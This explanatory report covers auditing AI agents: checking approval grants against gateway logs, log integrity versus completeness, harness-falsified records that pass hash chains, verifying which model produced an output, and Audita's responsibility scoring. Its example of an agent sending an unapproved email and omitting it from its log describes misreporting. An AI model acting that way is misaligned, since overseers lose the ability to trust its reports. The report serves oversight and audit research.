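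P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve each such email in advance through an authorisation server, which is separate from the agent and issues permissions called grants. A grant must name the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The auditor can use three records: the agent's own log, the server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that every external email must pass through. The case then goes through five states of the evidence:

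| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings let it email any address and include an approval step | Claim undecidable, because settings do not show what the agent sent |
| B | For one email, the agent's log names a grant, the server's log shows that a person approved it, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient | This email complied, but the others still need checking |
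| C | For another email, the agent's log has only a confirmation from its chat window, the gateway shows the delivery, and the server's complete log has no matching grant | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| D | For another email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the gateway's log lists four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the extra email, because a person may have used the same account |

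The auditor finds no grant in either State C or State D. In State C the server's log is complete, so the missing entry means that nobody issued a grant. In State D part of the log is lost and may have contained the grant, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should still report the loss separately as a record-keeping failure.

### Confirmation and authorisation

In State C, the agent's log contains a confirmation of the email from the chat window. The agent's own software wrote that entry, so it proves only that the interface recorded a confirmation under a user's account. A grant is stronger evidence because a separate server records it and ties it to the action's arguments. If the agent swapped the attachment after approval, the fingerprints would differ and the grant would not cover the email.

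Zhao and colleagues cite a September 2026 IETF draft on agent identity, under which a local confirmation is not authorisation by itself. But the draft's minimum list of log fields omits arguments such as the recipient, so a company could log every field on the list and still be unable to show what a person had approved.

Under P-7, one grant can cover several documents for the same recipient, so tying approvals to arguments does not require a separate click for every email. An auditor can still check the grant. Zhao and colleagues prefer such grants to approving each action separately, which may encourage people to accept whatever the machine proposes.

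### Why one violation is enough

Suppose the agent sent three emails in March. Emails *a* and *b* had valid grants, *c* had none, and the agent left *c* out of its log. The log would look the same if the agent had never sent *c*. The claim is false if the agent sent *c* and true if it didn't, but an auditor with only this log must give the same verdict either way. "Supported" would be wrong in the first case and "contradicted" in the second, so the only reliable verdict is "undecidable".

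Signatures, hash chains and anchors do not change this result, because they protect only the entries that the agent's software wrote. A log that omits *c* has the same entries, signatures and fingerprints as it would if *c* had never been sent. Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish a log's integrity, meaning nobody has altered its entries, from its completeness, meaning it has an entry for every event.

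A single violation can refute the claim, whatever else happened in March. If the records show that the agent sent an email and a complete log of grants contains none for that email, the claim is false in every history that fits those records. Supporting the claim requires evidence that would have revealed any violation. The mail gateway's log can provide this evidence if every email must pass through the gateway, but not if a script can upload the file by another route.

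The proof assumes that the gateway and the authorisation server keep accurate logs that the agent's team cannot alter. In the example, other teams at the same firm run both systems. That may satisfy an internal auditor, but a regulator who distrusts the whole firm would need a record from outside it. The proof also assumes that the agent's log never contains actions that didn't happen, but some software does log such actions.

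### The 28 false records

Zhao and colleagues cite *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied the harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools and usually writes the log. Dai and Yang's team added a hash chain to the log of Aider, a coding agent, and made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because the harness had computed the hashes from the false entries.

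The researchers also kept a second log outside the harness. A proxy recorded every message to and from the model, and another program recorded each process started and each file changed. Ordinary code then compared the two logs, counting entries found only in the outside log as omissions and entries found only in the harness's log as inventions. This comparison exposed all 28 false records.

That was an easy test, since the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting 84 new runs, then copied records and altered each copy in one place. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 originals. In an earlier test on five log formats, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but the rules fixed in advance for that test also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. The researchers reduced this to one by adding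 exceptions after reading the records.

Reading a log carefully was a poor substitute for comparing it with a second log. The best of three language models detected 49% of the alterations in one set of records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

Omissions also occur without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, calls were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one model. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

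The outside log is also incomplete. It records that a program finished and whether it reported an error, but it gets the printed text only from the harness's next message to the model, so it lacks the last output in a run. The company that keeps the log could rewrite it. For one set of runs, the researchers obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched the log.

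### Explaining an incident from its events

An auditor often needs to know how an incident happened as well as whether it broke a rule. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains incidents using fixed rules instead of a language model. Each statement in its report must cite the logged events that support it, and the system withholds a conclusion if a required event is missing. Anyone with the same log, policy and software version can reproduce the report exactly.

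In one example, a request from an untrusted user leads an agent to write to a protected file. AgentTriage reports a completed violation because it finds an attempt and a result with the same call number. The model's message that it has finished does not prove that the write happened. The text in the file also matches the text in the request, but AgentTriage does not report that the agent copied it, because no event records the copying.

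The researchers collected complete event records from 159 runs on five agent frameworks and tested AgentTriage's explanations on 120 cases that people had analysed independently. AgentTriage got every required part of the explanation right, including the evidence, in 85.8% of cases, compared with 68.3% for a language model that had to fill in the same form. The evidence did not support 3.6% of AgentTriage's statements. Two of the frameworks do not number their calls, so the recording software had to number them, and the explanations depend on those numbers being correct. AgentTriage cannot detect an event that its recorder missed, so it needs an outside log as much as any other audit does.

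### Did the stated model produce the output?

A decision record that names agent model 7.1 doesn't prove that this model produced the output, because the company's own software wrote the name. The company might have used a cheaper model, or an intruder might have replaced the output. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a user cannot reliably identify a model from its text. To check the record, an auditor can rerun the model, rely on attested hardware or ask for a cryptographic proof.

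Rerunning the model requires a copy of it and about as much computation as the original run. The main problem is that the same model can give different answers to the same input. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order of addition often depends on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (2025) explains that an auditor can demand an exact match if the hardware, software and order of calculations are fixed, but real services often vary all three.

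In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), researchers sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with the same random seed. The responses matched in most places but diverged in a small minority, occasionally into five or more continuations, so a mismatch between the logged output and a rerun is weak evidence that a company substituted another model. A malware classifier is usually easier to check because it is smaller and does not choose its output at random.

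With attested hardware, an auditor receives the same kind of signed software report that Omega's users receive. That software can run many models, so it must also verify the model's fingerprint before using it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that this protection reduced output by about 1–3% on well-configured servers and by 30–40% with standard software settings. In *EnclaveX* (2026), the attestation check took about 1.2 seconds, which matters little for a server that then runs for hours.

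These tests measured speed, not security. Bodea and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that recent designs keep overhead low partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. A company that owns its servers has physical access to them, so attestation is more convincing when someone else hosts the machines.

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The company first publishes a fingerprint-like commitment to the model, then proves for each output that the committed model computed it from the given input. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) did this for a model with 32 billion parameters. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself and cost about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. The proof was about 141 megabytes, and checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core.

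Sable has two serious restrictions. Its proofs cover only a version of the model that uses whole numbers throughout, so the company must serve that version to its users. In a test text, this version's most likely next token matched the ordinary version's at 86.3% of positions. The proofs also reveal some information about the model. About 20,000 of them would expose a secret model so completely that Solberg recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

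Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, keeps the model secret. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg reports that its proofs are only about 19 megabytes, but that each one checks a single token by default. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a truncated reply passes as a complete one.

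*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that reveals only the values along a path through the network. Committing to the whole computation took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an earlier system took 388 seconds to prove all of it for a model with seven billion parameters. The auditor gets less assurance, because each proof leaves most of the network unchecked.

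Given these overheads, a company could prove a sample of its agent's decisions, or the few that lead to a dispute, while attested hardware could cover all of them. Neither method shows that the model's decision was right or that the gate checked it.

### Dividing responsibility among agents

When several agents contribute to an incident, knowing which model produced each message is not enough to determine who was responsible. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) addresses this problem by requiring every agent to sign its messages, state the effect it intends, and cite the earlier messages it is acting on. After an incident, the system follows the citations back from the harm and discards any command whose effect did not contribute to the harm.

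Audita then looks for the smallest set of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm. If this set is *X*, and *W* is the set of other events that the analysis has to hold as they actually were, each agent with a message in *X* has a degree of responsibility of

ρ = 1 / (∣*X*∣ + ∣*W*∣)

where the bars mean the number of items in a set. If an agent belongs to several such sets, it receives the highest of the resulting values.

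Suppose two monitoring agents each order a network defender to disconnect a healthy payment server, and the server would have stayed online if both orders were removed but not if only one was. *X* therefore contains two messages, *W* is empty, and each monitoring agent has a degree of ½. These degrees need not add up to 1, because they are not shares. Audita also treats a required message that nobody sent, such as a supervisor's order to stop, as a possible cause.

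Before Audita reports a cause, it reruns the incident without that cause to confirm that the harm becomes less likely. It then reports which duties applied to each agent, whether the agent breached them, whether its conduct contributed to the outcome, and how much harm resulted. If two monitoring agents both contributed to the outcome but only one ignored its rules, only that agent was at fault.

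The guarantees hold only if the company can rerun the system exactly, the agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key. To get exact reruns, the researchers had to run one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. For models hosted by an outside provider, Audita can provide only statistical evidence from repeated runs.

Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of language models that solved school mathematics problems together. The total difference between the reported and true degrees of responsibility averaged 0.159 for Audita, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. In 300 simulated accidents with nobody at fault, Audita blamed no one, while the language model blamed someone every time, even though its instructions allowed it to answer "none".

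The comparison favours Audita because the researchers defined true responsibility with the same theory of causation that Audita uses. When Audita could only read old logs, without rerunning anything, it identified the responsible agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41–51% for the language models. Its verdicts also depend heavily on the registered duties. Changing only the standard of conduct changed the finding of fault in 69.8% of cases.

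Audita cannot detect influence outside the recorded messages. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination outside the log, Audita missed part of the responsibility but did not assign it to innocent agents. It also cannot analyse harm that builds up without occurring at a definite moment, such as when a series of doubtful decisions slowly distorts an application.

### What the records cannot settle

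Even with complete records, an auditor must use judgment when a rule has no exact test, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information. Zhao and colleagues also exclude legal responsibility from their verdicts, because breaking a company's policy is not the same as breaking the law.

Records also cannot show what an approver understood. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require that people overseeing high-risk systems can understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A log of approvals is not evidence of either. In the earlier example record, M. Okafor approved the email 78 seconds after the gate held it. That is long enough to read a short message, but the entry would be identical if Okafor had spent the time on something else and then clicked "approve".
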